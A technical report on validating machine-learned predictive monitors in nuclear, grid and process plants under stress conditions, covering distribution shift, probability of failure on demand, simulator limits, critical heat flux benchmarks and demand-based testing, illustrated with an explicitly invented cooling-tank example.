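# Validating the safety guarantees of predictive models in critical infrastructure under stress conditions

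## Predictive monitors, stress conditions and what a safety guarantee says

A predictive monitor is a model that forecasts the condition of a plant and warns before the plant crosses a safety limit. Engineers fit the model to recorded data instead of writing its rules by hand. Nuclear stations, power companies, water works and chemical plants have begun to use such models because an ordinary alarm sounds only once a temperature or pressure has reached a fixed threshold, and by then a failing pump may be close to breaking down. A model fitted to years of normal operation can detect a drift in the readings earlier.

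Showing that a predictive monitor will work in a heat wave, after a pipe break or with a broken gauge is much harder than showing that it works on ordinary days. These are examples of stress conditions, which are extreme loads, faults, rare transients or environmental changes that push the plant or its sensors away from normal operation. Training records contain few of them, and they are when a warning matters most, so good accuracy on ordinary days is weak evidence of safety. A plant owner needs a guarantee, which is a claim about a safety property that follows from stated assumptions by proof or by statistics. The safety property states precisely what must never happen, such as the plant crossing a limit without a warning.

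### From sensor readings to action

In a predictive monitor, sensors send readings to a model, which turns them into an expected value or a forecast. Software compares the result with a limit, and an alarm goes to an operator or sets off an automatic action. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts such tools as advanced condition monitoring. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, defines this as proactive maintenance that uses real-time data and models to assess a component, system or process. The models range from simple thresholds to machine learning.

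Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), which runs South Korea's nuclear plants, has a monitoring centre in Daejeon. One turbine at the Shin Kori 1 unit carries ten sensors that send readings there every second, according to Nuclear Engineering International. For the pumps that drive cooling water through the reactor, Ye, Choi and Jeon (2025), in *Implementation of predictive diagnosis algorithms for RCPs*, describe how a reading becomes an alarm. One of their algorithms, auto-associative kernel regression, works from stored readings of normal operation. For each new set of readings $x$ it computes what a healthy pump would show, as a weighted average of the stored sets $x_i$:

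$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ increases as $x_i$ gets closer to $x$. If the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ falls outside a permitted band, the software reports an abnormal state. Under the formula, $\hat{x}$ always lies within the range of the stored readings, so a healthy pump running at an unrecorded load can look faulty. KHNP was still validating the pump algorithms in May 2025.

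When a warning arrives, KHNP's staff look for the cause with the equipment manager of the plant concerned, according to Asia Business Daily's *Detecting Nuclear Power Plant Anomalies with AI and Holding Countermeasure Meetings in the Metaverse*. Nuclear Engineering International, citing an interview also used by The Korea Times (2024), reports 285 alarms since August 2022, of which 58, or about one in five, led the company to act. Some of the other 227 may have been false alarms, meaning warnings not followed by a hazard, but the count does not separate them. It also leaves out missed alarms, meaning hazards that a monitor does not warn of in time, and a safety claim depends most on those.

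The Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), which owns South Korea's grid, has an early-warning application called Siren-X that monitors the generating equipment feeding the grid. It compares live data with expected values and raises an alarm when the deviation reaches a preset threshold, according to Power Magazine. A monitor for the network itself would forecast the load on a line or the voltage at a substation, then compare the forecast with live data and raise alarms in the same way.

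The KHNP and KEPCO tools infer future problems from a gap that exists now, while other monitors forecast a number and compare it with a limit. Southern Nuclear (2025), a US plant operator, reports on one such monitor, from the company Blue Wave, that forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors. It credits the monitor with cutting prediction bias by up to 75% compared with traditional methods. That figure is of little use for a safety claim, because "up to" gives the best case and bias is an average. A single large error at the wrong time can cause a missed alarm even when the average error is small.

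### Advice and protection

Most monitors in nuclear use today are only advisory. *Нейросети на страже АЭС* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Russian state company Rosatom began trials of one such system at three nuclear plants. The system forecasts how a deviation will develop and sends specialists a notice with likely causes, and the plant's staff decide what to do. If an advisory monitor misses a hazard, the staff lose lead time, but the plant's fixed alarms and automatic shutdowns remain as a backup.

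A monitor can also be part of a protective function, which must bring the plant to a safe state when a hazard arises. This function links a sensor and logic to a valve, a breaker or an operator's action. If the monitor fails to raise an alarm, the plant loses a barrier it depends on. The standard of evidence should therefore be higher, and the NRC is exploring a scheme that scales its scrutiny with the safety significance of the equipment.

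A predictive monitor that starts out giving advice can become part of a plant's protection. In Power Magazine's *Fewer People, Older Assets, Higher Stakes*, Ahmed Wafi of the equipment maker Schneider Electric recommends starting with advice that engineers check, then moving to automatic control one loop at a time. A monitor can also take on a protective role without controlling any equipment. Iyengar lists work on monitoring check valves, which let fluid pass in one direction only, as an alternative to testing them every quarter. A plant that drops the quarterly test because of the monitor is relying on it for protection, even if the plant still calls it advisory.

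In an exercise run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, regulators and plant operators considered a similar case, an AI tool that would justify running a plant closer to its limits. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers, such as a rule-based layer or a physics model that corroborates the AI output. Such barriers can serve as a fallback, meaning a simpler, separately justified action or protection for when the model should not be trusted.

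### The cooling tank

One example will run through all the methods. It is invented, numbers included.

A tank with a floor area of 20 m² holds cooling water for a process plant, normally at a level of 3.0 m. A pump draws off 2 m³ a minute and a supply line replaces it. If the level falls below 2.0 m, the pump begins to suck air and the plant loses its cooling. Once a minute, a neural network uses the last hour of readings (level, inflow, outflow and water temperature) to forecast the level ten minutes ahead, and raises an alarm if the forecast is below 2.0 m. Operators then need five minutes to open a reserve supply.

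If the supply line fails, the tank loses 2 m³ a minute, so the level drops by 2/20 = 0.1 m a minute and reaches 2.0 m after ten minutes. The monitor has five minutes to detect the failure.

The safety property is then that the level never falls below 2.0 m unless the monitor has raised an alarm between ten and five minutes before. An alarm four minutes ahead counts as missed, since the operators can no longer act on it. A demand is any occasion when the monitor should raise an alarm, which here means any episode in which the level would fall below 2.0 m without intervention. This includes episodes in which a good alarm leads the operators to open the reserve supply and the level never crosses the limit. The plant's log then shows an alarm without a hazard, which an analyst who reads only the log will mistake for a false alarm.

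### Five kinds of stress

Any claim about the monitor needs an operating envelope, the range of plant states and inputs that the claim covers. In the tank example, the envelope covers levels from 2.0 to 3.5 m, outflows up to 3 m³ a minute, water between 5 and 35 °C and working sensors. Nuclear News reports that participants in the Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise wanted similarly tight boundaries to keep an AI application within the conditions of its training.

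Stress can begin well inside the envelope, with extreme but permitted values. On the hottest afternoon of the year, the pump draws 3 m³ a minute. If the supply fails then, the level drops by 0.15 m a minute and reaches 2.0 m in six minutes and forty seconds. The operators need five of those minutes, so the monitor has one minute and forty seconds, or one or two forecasts, to forecast correctly. Even with the same average error, the network has far less room for a mistake than on a mild day.

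Some situations have never been recorded. Each reading may lie in its usual range while the combination is new, such as a high inflow with a falling level. This is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one that is unlike the training data by some stated measure. The definition has to include the measure because whether an input counts as unusual depends on it. Real plants have this problem especially with failures. Ye and colleagues had too little failure data on reactor coolant pumps to train a fault classifier effectively, so they developed expert rules to compensate.

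Sensor faults are a common form of stress. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026) records that Scott Nedrow of Curtiss-Wright, which sells monitoring software to power plants, told the May 2026 meeting that bad or unreliable instruments account for most of the alarms from its models. The company's slides for the meeting describe a case in which the control system showed a bearing oil pump as running after it had tripped without an alarm. Staff investigated because the oil was about 20 °F warmer than it should have been, and starting the second pump brought the temperature down. The oil temperature helped reveal the fault because it was measured independently of the pump's status. In the tank, a level gauge stuck at 3.0 m can be detected in a similar way as long as both flow meters work, because their readings show more water leaving than arriving. If a flow meter fails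 as well, the stuck gauge may go unnoticed.

When a plant has physically changed, its sensors can still read correctly, but the machine no longer behaves as it did in the records. Metroscope, a diagnostics firm, described such a case at the NRC meeting. Drain valves on a steam turbine had stayed open after start-up, reducing output by 6 MW. A model built for near-steady operation detected the loss and attributed it to a drain leak, but could not identify which valve was leaking. A separate model of start-ups identified three leaking valves. The equivalent for the tank is a leak between the tank and the outflow meter.

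Deliberate manipulation differs from all of these because it is not random. An intruder who can alter the readings will look for the few values that keep the forecast above 2.0 m while the tank drains. A failure rate averaged over natural conditions does not apply when someone chooses the conditions. Only a claim that covers every input in a stated set helps, and only if the altered readings stay within that set.

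### Distribution shift

In statistical terms, stress often appears as distribution shift: a difference between the data on which engineers trained or calibrated a model and the data it meets in use. Let $x$ be an hour of tank readings and let $y$ record whether the level falls below 2.0 m in the next ten minutes. The joint probability of the two splits in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

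Shift can enter through different factors, with different consequences for the monitor.

Under covariate shift, only $P(x)$ changes, and the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For example, a hot summer brings many more hours of high outflow, but the same water balance still governs the tank. The monitor may still do well if its training data included enough such hours, but it may do badly if it has to extrapolate.

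Under label shift, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x \mid y)$ does not, so hazards become more or less frequent but look the same. Suppose an ageing supply pump now fails every six months instead of every two years. The monitor misses the same share of demands as before, but the number of missed alarms per year quadruples. A test result expressed per demand therefore remains valid after the shift, while a claim expressed per year does not.

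The third form, concept shift, alters $P(y \mid x)$, the relation between readings and outcome. Suppose the supply controller has always raised the inflow when the level sank to 2.4 m, so every dip in the records recovers. If a technician changes that setting, the next dip will look exactly like the old ones until the level passes 2.4 m. Up to that point, a network trained on those records will forecast a recovery, and a check for unfamiliar inputs would find nothing unusual. At 0.1 m a minute, the level then reaches the limit in only four minutes, so an alarm raised when the readings first look odd comes too late.

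Real stress usually takes several forms at once. In a single month, a drought can raise the outflow, wear out the supply pump and prompt the staff to change the controller.

### Deterministic, probabilistic and statistical guarantees

A deterministic guarantee holds for every case in a stated set. For the tank, it might be that the forecast differs from the result of the water-balance equation by at most 0.1 m whenever every reading from the last hour lies within the envelope. The 0.1 m is a verified bound, a limit on a model's output or error that someone has proved for every input in the set. The guarantee involves no probability, and it does not cover inputs even slightly outside the set.

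A probabilistic guarantee is calculated from an assumed probability model. For example, if supply failures occur at a certain rate and the level gauge has random errors of a certain size, the probability of a missed alarm is at most 1%. If the assumed rate or error size is wrong, the 1% bound may not hold.

With a statistical guarantee the evidence is a finite sample, which adds a second layer of uncertainty, because the sample itself may be a lucky one. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, recommend keeping the two layers apart:

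$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\Pr_{\Omega}[\text{guarantee}] \ge 1-\alpha\,\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability is over what happens in operation ($\Omega$), and the outer one is over the collection of the data ($\mathcal{D}$). With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the monitor works in at least 99% of cases, and the procedure behind that claim gives a correct answer for at least 95% of the data sets the engineers might have collected, so it would be wrong to quote the 99% without the 95%.

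A monitor may forecast a range, such as 2.3 to 2.7 m, instead of a single level. A statistical guarantee for such forecasts can specify their coverage, which is the share of cases in which the true value lies within the predicted range. Methods that guarantee a certain coverage often rely on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration data and new data together would not change their joint probability. This assumption fails when a tank springs a leak, because the new readings no longer follow the same pattern as the calibration data.

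In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that statistical guarantees are the most we can expect for learned components. They point out that formal verification can handle only a limited number of neurons or of inputs that may vary. Engineers sometimes treat conventional safety software as possibly perfect, but they can't do so with learned models, whose failures are too easy to find. The argument is strongest for large networks that interpret images. The tank monitor takes sixty readings from each of four sensors, or 240 inputs, and a proof is a more realistic aim for a small network with that many inputs.

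### Probability of failure on demand

Safety engineers usually express the reliability of a protective function as its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when it is needed. Bensalem and colleagues carry the idea over to a learned classifier $\mathcal{N}$. With $f(x)$ as the correct answer for input $x$ and $O_p(x)$ as the probability of meeting that input, the error is

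$$G = \sum_x \mathbf{1}\{\mathcal{N}(x) \neq f(x)\} \times O_p(x)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. $O_p$ is the operational profile, the relative frequency of each situation met in use. They treat this sum as equivalent to the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

A monitor's error rate in testing estimates its probability of failure on demand (PFD) only if the test profile consists entirely of demands. Suppose the tank has one demand every two years. The monitor makes 1,051,200 forecasts in that time, and about ten of them should trigger an alarm. A device that never raises an alarm would be right about 99.999% of the time, but its PFD would be 1 because it would miss every demand.

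Training may also be unable to remove part of the error. If identical readings over an hour are sometimes followed by a fall below 2.0 m and sometimes not, any monitor that uses only those readings will sometimes be wrong. Bensalem and colleagues call this the Bayes error and note that better data collection can reduce it. For the tank, that could mean adding another sensor.

The scale for judging a PFD comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Ladkin (2008) explains that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses the standard to judge whether a system has reduced risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which English law requires. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SIL). Each level corresponds to a band of average PFD for functions in low-demand mode, which the sensor manufacturer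 Pepperl+Fuchs gives as at most one demand a year. PR electronics, a maker of industrial signal devices, lists the bands below.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Failures at most |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 1 in 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 demands |

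Functions that face more frequent or continuous demands have a different table, which uses dangerous failures per hour. For low-demand functions, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* derives the required PFD from the demand rate and the tolerable hazard rate. In the simplest case, the required PFD is the tolerable hazard rate divided by the demand rate. If the tank has 0.5 demands a year and its owner will accept one unwarned fall below 2.0 m in a thousand years, the required PFD is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, in the SIL 2 band.

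That 0.002 applies to the whole protective function, including the level gauge, the alarm and the operator who has to open the reserve supply, so only part of it is available for the neural network.

### From the model to the plant

Every guarantee described so far comes out of an analysis done on a model and a body of data, and what the owner cares about is the real tank. Li and colleagues give this gap a precise form. An abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$ is a property of a model $m$ together with the material used to build or check it, $x$, such as training data. An operational guarantee $G$ is a falsifiable statement about a real system $w$ in its environment $e$. An assumption $A$ concerns all four at once, written $u = (w, e, m, x)$, and it connects the two:

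$$(m,x \models \hat{G}) \;\land\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w,e \models G)$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". If the model has the property and the assumption holds, the real system has the property too.

For the tank, $\hat{G}$ might be a proof that, in a simulation, the network raises an alarm at least five minutes before every fall below 2.0 m. $A$ would have to include the assumptions that the level gauge is accurate to 2 cm, that readings arrive every minute, that no water leaves except through the outflow meter and that the controller keeps its setting. If any one of these does not hold, the proof is still correct, but it no longer supports a conclusion about the plant, even though the monitor may still work there.

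Li and colleagues also require that assumptions be falsifiable. This rules out "the environment behaves reasonably" but allows "no distribution shift", which statistical tests can contradict. They warn that if the distribution does shift, the confidence figures of monitors based on conformal prediction (a way of putting error margins around forecasts) can no longer be trusted. Their survey includes a good example of a specific assumption. Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay prove a safety result for a controller with missing measurements on the assumption that no more than a fixed number of readings goes missing in any window of a fixed length, which an engineer can check against the plant's data log.

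Assumptions of that quality are uncommon. The survey covers 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls or monitors a physical process, and extracts 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety is the most common kind of guarantee, at 27% of the labels. Of the assumption labels, 53.8% concern the system model and 8.5% concern sensing and perception combined. Assumptions about the behaviour of neural networks are rare for every type of guarantee, even where networks are common in the implementation. Most papers treat the network as another smooth function within a larger model. The few that state something specific typically mention a training-time property, such as a limit on how much a small change in the input can change the output (a Lipschitz bound).

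The survey is direct evidence of how researchers write but only indirect evidence about plants. The assumptions were sorted by hand, and the survey acknowledges that its broad category for system abstraction may include statements about sensors or networks. Page limits may also explain some omissions. Even so, the gap matters in practice, because when a guarantee fails and nobody has stated what requirements the network had to meet, investigators cannot tell whether the network was at fault.

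It also weakens the safety case, which is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Li and colleagues ask researchers to report at least a few numbers for each learned component, including Lipschitz bounds, calibration errors and the limits of the operating domain. For the tank, a Lipschitz bound might be that an error of 1 cm in all the level readings moves the forecast by no more than 3 cm. With a gauge accurate to 2 cm, the forecast could then be off by 6 cm from gauge error alone, and the alarm threshold would have to be 2.06 m or higher to allow for this.

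## What plant records and simulators can show about stress

Every method for validating a predictive monitor needs data on how the plant behaves under stress, and a well-run plant produces very little of it. The invented cooling tank has about one demand every two years, so ten years of records contain more than five million forecasts but only about five demands. That is far too few to support a claim that the probability of failure on demand is near 0.002. Storing readings every second instead of every minute would add detail about those demands but would not add more of them.

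Protection systems further limit what the records contain, because they stop a transient before it reaches the states of most interest. Suppose the tank's owner installs a float switch that opens an emergency supply whenever the level sinks to 2.2 m. From then on, no record contains a lower level. Some models, such as the weighted average in the Korean pump algorithm, cannot forecast values outside the range of their training data. A tank monitor of that type, trained on these records, would never forecast less than 2.2 m, so it would never raise an alarm. Its log would show no false alarms and no unwarned falls below 2.0 m while the float switch worked, but the monitor would give no warning if the switch failed and the level fell further.

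Owners can pool records from similar plants to get more examples of failures. They then have to show that the pumps, sensors and control settings are similar enough for one plant's failures to resemble another's.

### When the plant changes

Old records may not reflect a plant's current condition. Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring* that US nuclear plants must carry out condition monitoring and preventive maintenance at least once per refuelling cycle or every 24 months, whichever is shorter. Each round of work can include replacing a seal, recalibrating a gauge or changing a setting. Ageing also changes the readings. For their study of leaks in reactor coolant pumps, Godbole and colleagues used separate simulated data sets for the beginning, middle and end of life.

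If a technician changed the tank's supply controller three years ago, only one or two of the five recorded demands reflect the plant as it is now. The engineers can discard the older records and have almost no data, or keep them and assume that the change did not affect what a demand looks like. Either choice can be reasonable, but if they keep the older records, they should state that the guarantee depends on this assumption.

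Sensor drift is harder to notice because it also distorts the readings used to check the forecasts. The network learns to forecast what the gauge will read in ten minutes, which can differ from the true level. If the gauge drifts until it reads 10 cm too high, the forecasts still match the later readings, and the error statistics don't get worse. In a supply failure, however, the forecast now crosses 2.0 m too late. When the level drops by 0.1 m a minute, the 10 cm error reduces the monitor's five minutes to four. On the hottest afternoon, when the level drops by 0.15 m a minute, it reduces 100 seconds to 60. Retraining does not help, since the drifted readings become the new training data. The owner needs a measurement that does not depend on the gauge, such as one from a dipstick.

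### When operators act on a warning

When operators act on a correct warning and prevent the hazard, they also remove the evidence that the warning was correct. Suppose that over twenty years the tank monitor faces ten demands, warns in time of nine and misses one. It also raises six false alarms. Operators prevent all nine hazards they were warned about, so the log contains fifteen alarms without a hazard and one hazard without an alarm. An analyst who takes the log literally will conclude that the monitor misses every hazard, when it actually misses one in ten.

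Retraining on such a log can make the monitor worse. The level recovered in nine of the ten recorded steep falls, but only because the operators intervened. The network may learn to predict recovery after a steep fall and therefore raise no alarm, in which case the operators would not make the intervention that recovery depends on.

A better log would include the time and nature of every operator action, so that engineers can work out what would have happened without it. If the operators opened the reserve supply at 2.4 m while the level was dropping by 0.1 m a minute, the level would otherwise have reached 2.0 m four minutes later, so the episode counts as a demand. This holds only if the normal supply would not have come back by itself. For a pump with a worn bearing, the same calculation is far less certain, and nobody can say how many of the 58 alarms on which KHNP acted prevented a breakdown.

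Engineers can avoid the problem for a while by running the monitor without showing its alarms to the operators. But operators still respond to the plant's fixed alarms, and few owners would withhold a credible warning of a serious hazard from their staff.

### Forecasts in Winter Storm Elliott

Power grids meter demand continuously and have far more data than a single tank, but their forecasts can still be wrong in rare weather. On 23 December 2022, as Winter Storm Elliott crossed the eastern United States, the temperature fell 29 °F in twelve hours in the area served by PJM, the largest US grid operator. PJM's analysis found no sharper drop in a decade, according to Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*.

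Most short-term forecasts of peak demand for 23 and 24 December were too low, with a mean error just below 10%. These figures come from *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact*, a summary by the Midwest Reliability Organization, which took part in the official inquiry. One grid operator's day-ahead forecast for 23 December was as much as 11.6% too low, according to the inquiry's presentation, quoted in Power Magazine. At 05:45 that morning, PJM forecast demand of 119,745 MW for eight o'clock the next day. That was 8.62% too low, a shortfall of more than 10,000 MW, according to Sotkiewicz's *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*.

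The Southwest Power Pool, which had a 9% error in its peak forecasts, told S&P Global that it lacked "adequate historical data" on extreme wind chill. It added that its models may have lowered their forecasts to account for snow and ice that never came. Not every load-forecasting model is machine-learned, but any model fitted to past winters can have this problem. Some of the error may also have come from the weather forecasts used as input. The Texas grid operator found that the cold arrived faster and was more severe than national weather models had predicted. Rerunning a load model with the measured temperatures would separate the two causes, because any remaining error would come from the load model.

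The true errors may have been larger than the published ones. *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets grid reliability standards (NERC), reports that PJM asked customers to use less electricity and that several operators in the south-east disconnected customers, cutting more than 5,400 MW in all. As a result, metered demand was lower than what people wanted to use. Unless analysts add the difference back, a forecast that was too low looks more accurate than it was.

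Low forecasts were only part of the problem. FERC and NERC report that 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly unavailable at the worst moment. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), PJM had studied extreme demand, a gas pipeline disruption and other severe scenarios before the winter, and had found enough generation in all of them. The report lists these as separate studies, but the storm brought high demand and power station failures at the same time.

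### Simulated pump faults

Engineers use simulators to study stress conditions that plant records lack. A simulator calculates the state of a plant from equations, one time step at a time. Its users can simulate a pump failure as often as they like and let the accident continue past the point where a real plant's protection systems would intervene. They also know when each fault began and what would have happened if nobody had reacted.

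NRC staff tried this for the recirculation pumps that drive water through the core of a boiling water reactor. In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) recorded about four hours of normal full-power operation on a full-scope training simulator, with one reading a second. From 46 recorded quantities they chose seven by expert judgement: the reactor power and, for each of two pumps, the flow and the pressures at the upper and lower seals. They then simulated a runaway, an upper seal failure and a lower seal failure in each pump. Each of these six faults had 500 runs of sixty seconds, with severities from 0.1% to 50% in steps of 0.1%.

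With these data they trained two neural networks. One is an autoencoder, which compresses a few seconds of readings into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals. It trained only on normal operation, so a poor reconstruction suggests that something is wrong. The measure is the mean squared error between the readings $X_i$ and the reconstructions $\hat{X}_i$:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(X_i - \hat{X}_i\right)^2$$

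If the error exceeds a threshold, the software reports an anomaly and passes the readings to the other network, which names the fault.

In 27 simulated hours, each with at least one fault, the pair detected and correctly named every case. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average and 42.5 seconds at the 95th percentile. The researchers first set the threshold at the largest error in the normal training data, then doubled it because it flagged normal operation as faulty. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes small faults easier to miss. Since they describe this adjustment as part of the final test, the 27 runs are not an independent check of the new threshold.

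The naming network's accuracy of 99.92% also needs careful interpretation. The researchers shuffled all 3,000 short runs and kept a tenth of them for testing. Because their simulator is deterministic, a test run with a severity of 10.0% is almost identical to the runs at 9.9% and 10.1%, and most such neighbouring runs were used for training. A good score on this test is evidence that the network can interpolate between similar runs, but hardly any evidence of how it would handle a new kind of fault.

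Villarreal and colleagues tested a new kind of fault, a leak in a heat exchanger tube. The autoencoder could not distinguish it from normal operation. They also trained a new classifier on all seven faults, and it performed worse than the old one, including on the original six. They believe this happened because the seven chosen quantities did not capture the leak's effect. If they are right, simulating more leaks would not have helped, and the monitor needs a different sensor.

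The researchers advise developers to work out how the equipment can fail before choosing what to measure, because otherwise a monitor may prompt needless repairs or miss necessary ones. They also acknowledge gaps in their data. Every fault appeared instantly, so it is unknown how the classifier would respond to a slow one. The autoencoder was given only full-power data, although a reactor also runs normally at reduced power before refuelling. Neither network has processed real readings, which are likely to be noisy and irregular. The researchers recommend supplementing simulated data with real data before such a model goes into service.

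### Wrong parameters and missing physics

Errors in a simulator limit how well a monitor trained on its simulated faults can work in a real plant. Engineers usually check the simulator first against steady operation, which is the easiest comparison to make but the least informative about accidents. They then check it against recorded transients, such as a planned pump stop, and finally against laboratory experiments for conditions that the plant must never reach.

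The tank makes the reason visible. Its simulator could consist of a single equation for the water balance, where $h$ is the level, $A$ the floor area and $q$ the flow in and out:

$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}$$

In normal operation the level is constant and both sides of the equation are zero, whatever the value of $A$. A simulator with a floor area of 25 m² instead of 20 m² would therefore match years of normal records perfectly. When the supply fails, the simulated level would fall by 2/25 = 0.08 m a minute and reach 2.0 m after twelve and a half minutes, while the real tank takes ten. A monitor that learned this slower fall would not forecast a crossing within ten minutes until the level had fallen to 2.8 m. The real tank takes two minutes to fall that far, which uses up two of the five minutes the monitor has.

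This is an error in a parameter, and one short transient is enough to reveal it. If the supply stops for two minutes, and in that time the tank loses 4 m³ and its level drops by 0.2 m, the floor area must be 4/0.2 = 20 m². If the data leave some doubt, the engineers can repeat each simulation with areas from 18 to 22 m² and require a timely alarm in all of them.

A different problem arises when a simulator leaves out some of the physics. Suppose the supply pipe enters the tank below the waterline and breaks just outside it. Unless a check valve stops it, water runs back out through the pipe, say at 1 m³ a minute. If the simulator allows the inflow to fall to zero but never reverse, the simulated level drops by 0.1 m a minute and the real one by 0.15 m. In the real tank, the monitor then has as little time as on the hottest afternoon.

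A recorded pump stop would not reveal this error, because nothing flows backwards while the pipe is intact. Adjusting the floor area does not fix it either, because an area of 13.3 m² would reproduce the pipe break but make every ordinary supply failure too fast. Someone has to think of reverse flow so that the programmers can allow for it. Running more simulations, or searching them for rare failures, only repeats the omission. Many accidents involve effects such as boiling, reverse flow or air in a pump that matter little in normal operation.

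### Critical heat flux outside the training range

Laboratory experiments can reach conditions that a plant has to avoid. Critical heat flux is the rate of heating at which boiling water abruptly loses much of its ability to cool a hot surface. Beyond this limit, the metal heats up quickly and a fuel rod may fail, so reactor designers need to predict it well. A task force set up in 2022 by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency organised a comparison of learned models that predict critical heat flux. OECD/NEA's *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (2023) specifies the comparison.

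*Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions. The participants trained their models on a public NRC database of 24,579 measurements, all from vertical, evenly heated tubes. The organisers then tested the models on 560 measurements that the participants had not seen. About 250 of these lay outside the training range, because the tube was wider than 16 mm or the mass flux was above 8,000 kg of coolant per square metre per second. The baseline was a lookup table that engineers already use.

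| Test data | Error of the best models compared with the lookup table |
|---|---|
| Public database | up to 3 to 5 times lower |
| Unseen, within the training range | up to 2 to 3 times lower |
| Unseen, tubes wider than 16 mm | up to 2 times lower |
| Unseen, mass flux above 8,000 kg/m²s | no comparison possible |

The best models still beat the table on wide tubes, but by a smaller margin, and the figures cover only those models. Le Corre and colleagues report a significant loss of accuracy outside the training range, as they had expected. On wide tubes, neural networks lost more accuracy than models built from decision trees, possibly because a tree's output stays constant beyond the last training value, while a neural network can continue a slope in the wrong direction. A constant output would be dangerous for the tank, because the forecast could not fall below the lowest recorded level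 and so would not trigger the alarm.

The organisers define the training range by its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that encloses all training points in five dimensions. A new point outside the hull counts as extrapolation. Predictions inside the hull can still be inaccurate, because it can contain large regions with no training points. When the organisers varied one quantity at a time and held the others fixed, the models disagreed widely wherever measurements were lacking, even within the range of the data.

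A low median error can hide very large individual errors, even when training and test data come from the same source. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026) tested three learned models on a randomly held-out 5% of the cleaned NRC database. Their median errors were between 6.0% and 6.5%, but their largest errors were 294%, 333% and 395%. If these percentages are relative to the measured value, as is usual, a positive prediction can be at most 100% too low. The largest errors must then be overestimates, unless a model predicted a physically impossible negative value. Overestimates are the dangerous kind of error because they make the reactor appear to have more margin than it has.

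A separate database does not guarantee an independent test, because it may contain some of the same measurements. Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data*, compiled 651 measurements on evenly heated tubes from a Korean report and found that 187 of them overlapped, or might overlap, with the NRC database. They recommend keeping closely matched records together when dividing the data, so that the training set does not contain near copies of test cases.

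They also collected 888 measurements on tubes that were heated unevenly. A neural network trained on even heating predicted other evenly heated cases fairly well but lost much of its accuracy on uneven ones. Its five inputs are the tube's diameter and heated length, the pressure, the mass flux and the steam content. None of these inputs describes where the heat enters, a gap much like missing physics. Two tubes that differ only in where the heat enters therefore get the same prediction, however much the network is trained on those inputs. An older formula, Bowring's correlation, had a root mean square error of 27% for even heating and 74% for uneven heating. The lookup table's error was about 20% for even heating and 36% for uneven heating, where a correction factor was applied. Bourisaw and colleagues ran these calculations before they had finished correcting the data, so the figures are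 preliminary.

*Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) describes the use of learned heat-flux models in CTF, a simulator that calculates flow and heat transfer in reactor cores. The paper reports a first test on 2,458 held-out cases, all with even heating. If engineers use such a simulator to generate training data for a monitor, errors in the heat-flux model pass into the monitor, and test data from the same simulator will contain the same errors.

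## Testing on sampled demands to bound the miss rate

Engineers can run the monitor on a large sample of demands from plant records or a simulator and count the missed alarms. This test does not require looking inside the model, so it works for a neural network as well as for any other program. It gives a statistical guarantee on the miss rate, the share of demands that the monitor misses. The miss rate is the monitor's contribution to the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of the whole protective function.

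For the invented tank, each test case is a whole episode. It starts at least an hour before the supply fails, because the network uses the last hour of readings, and ends when the level would exceed 2.0 m. The monitor passes if it raises an alarm at least five minutes before that moment. These tests do not measure false alarms, and a device that sounded all day would pass every case, so the engineers also have to test the monitor on ordinary operation.

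### Tests without a single miss

Suppose the monitor misses each demand with probability $p$, whatever happened on the others. The chance that it gets through $n$ demands without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The engineers choose $n$ large enough that a monitor with miss rate $p$ would pass with a probability of at most $1-C$, where $C$ is the confidence they want:

$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

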